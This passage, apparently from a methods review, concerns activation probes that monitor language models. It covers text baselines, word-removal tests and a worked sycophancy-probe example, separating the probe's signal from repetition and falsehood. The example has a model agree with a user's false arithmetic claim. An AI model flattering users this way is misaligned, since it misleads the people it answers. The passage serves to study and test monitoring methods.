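A text baseline helps answer that question. In the data behind those scores, a bag-of-words model separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. In the compliance audit, a direction trained on the sentiment of film reviews reached 0.914. Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their probe should clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains, and it did so in 11.

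Removing words from the text is a harsher test. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that this reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that low means the probes usually ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, whereas losing the signal would have given a score near 0.5. The removal probably changed harmful and harmless prompts in different ways, so the result shows that the probes depend on the words but doesn't cleanly measure how much.

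Failed checks also support only limited conclusions. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, used a probe to try to decode what would have followed from an option that a model did not choose. The probe was right on both members of a pair 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. Sion does not conclude that the model never represents such alternatives, because the result concerns one probe on one kind of task.

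### Working through a disagreement

Splitting the score often shows why two statistics give different results for the same text. Suppose a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model replies "I think 18 − 12 = 5." A sycophancy probe raises an alarm if the last token's score is above 1.0 or the mean score is above 0.5. The table compares this reply with a correct one, using hypothetical scores from a single direction.

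| Part of the reply | Score if the answer is 5 | Score if the answer is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First nine tokens, total | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Answer | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Full stop (last token) | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Mean of all eleven tokens | 0.16 | −0.49 |

The last token raises an alarm for the wrong answer, but the mean does not. The first nine tokens have the same hidden states in both replies because the text is the same up to that point. These tokens lower the mean without helping to tell the replies apart, so the absence of an alarm from the mean is not evidence that the reply is harmless.

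This explains the disagreement, but the alarm could still mean only that the reply repeats the user's claim. Bajwa and Poesio did not test their sycophancy probes for that shortcut, though their results allow a partial check. In their training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a user who is right. If the test data have the same share,

AUROC = 0.71 × A₁ + 0.29 × A₂,

where A₁ is the chance that a sycophantic reply scores above a correction, and A₂ is the chance that it scores above a justified agreement. A detector of pure repetition would have A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 0.5, for an AUROC of 0.855. Since A₁ cannot exceed 1, A₂ must be at least (AUROC − 0.71)/0.29. The table applies this to the probes whose directions are differences of class averages.

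| Test data | Pooling | AUROC | Lowest possible A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as in training | Last token | 0.976 | 0.92 |
| Same subjects as in training | Mean | 0.928 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic | Last token | 0.879 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic | Mean | 0.802 | 0.32 |

On familiar subjects, the last-token probe clearly detects more than repetition. The evidence is much weaker for arithmetic, where a mediocre repetition detector could have produced the result for the mean.

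All of these results could also come from a probe that detects false answers rather than sycophancy, because every sycophantic reply in the data is false and every other reply is true. A builder could test this by adding replies that wrongly contradict a user who is right. If those also score high, the probe is detecting falsehood. Until someone runs that test, a reviewer who gets a last-token alarm should check whether the answer is correct, and should not report that the model gave in to the user.
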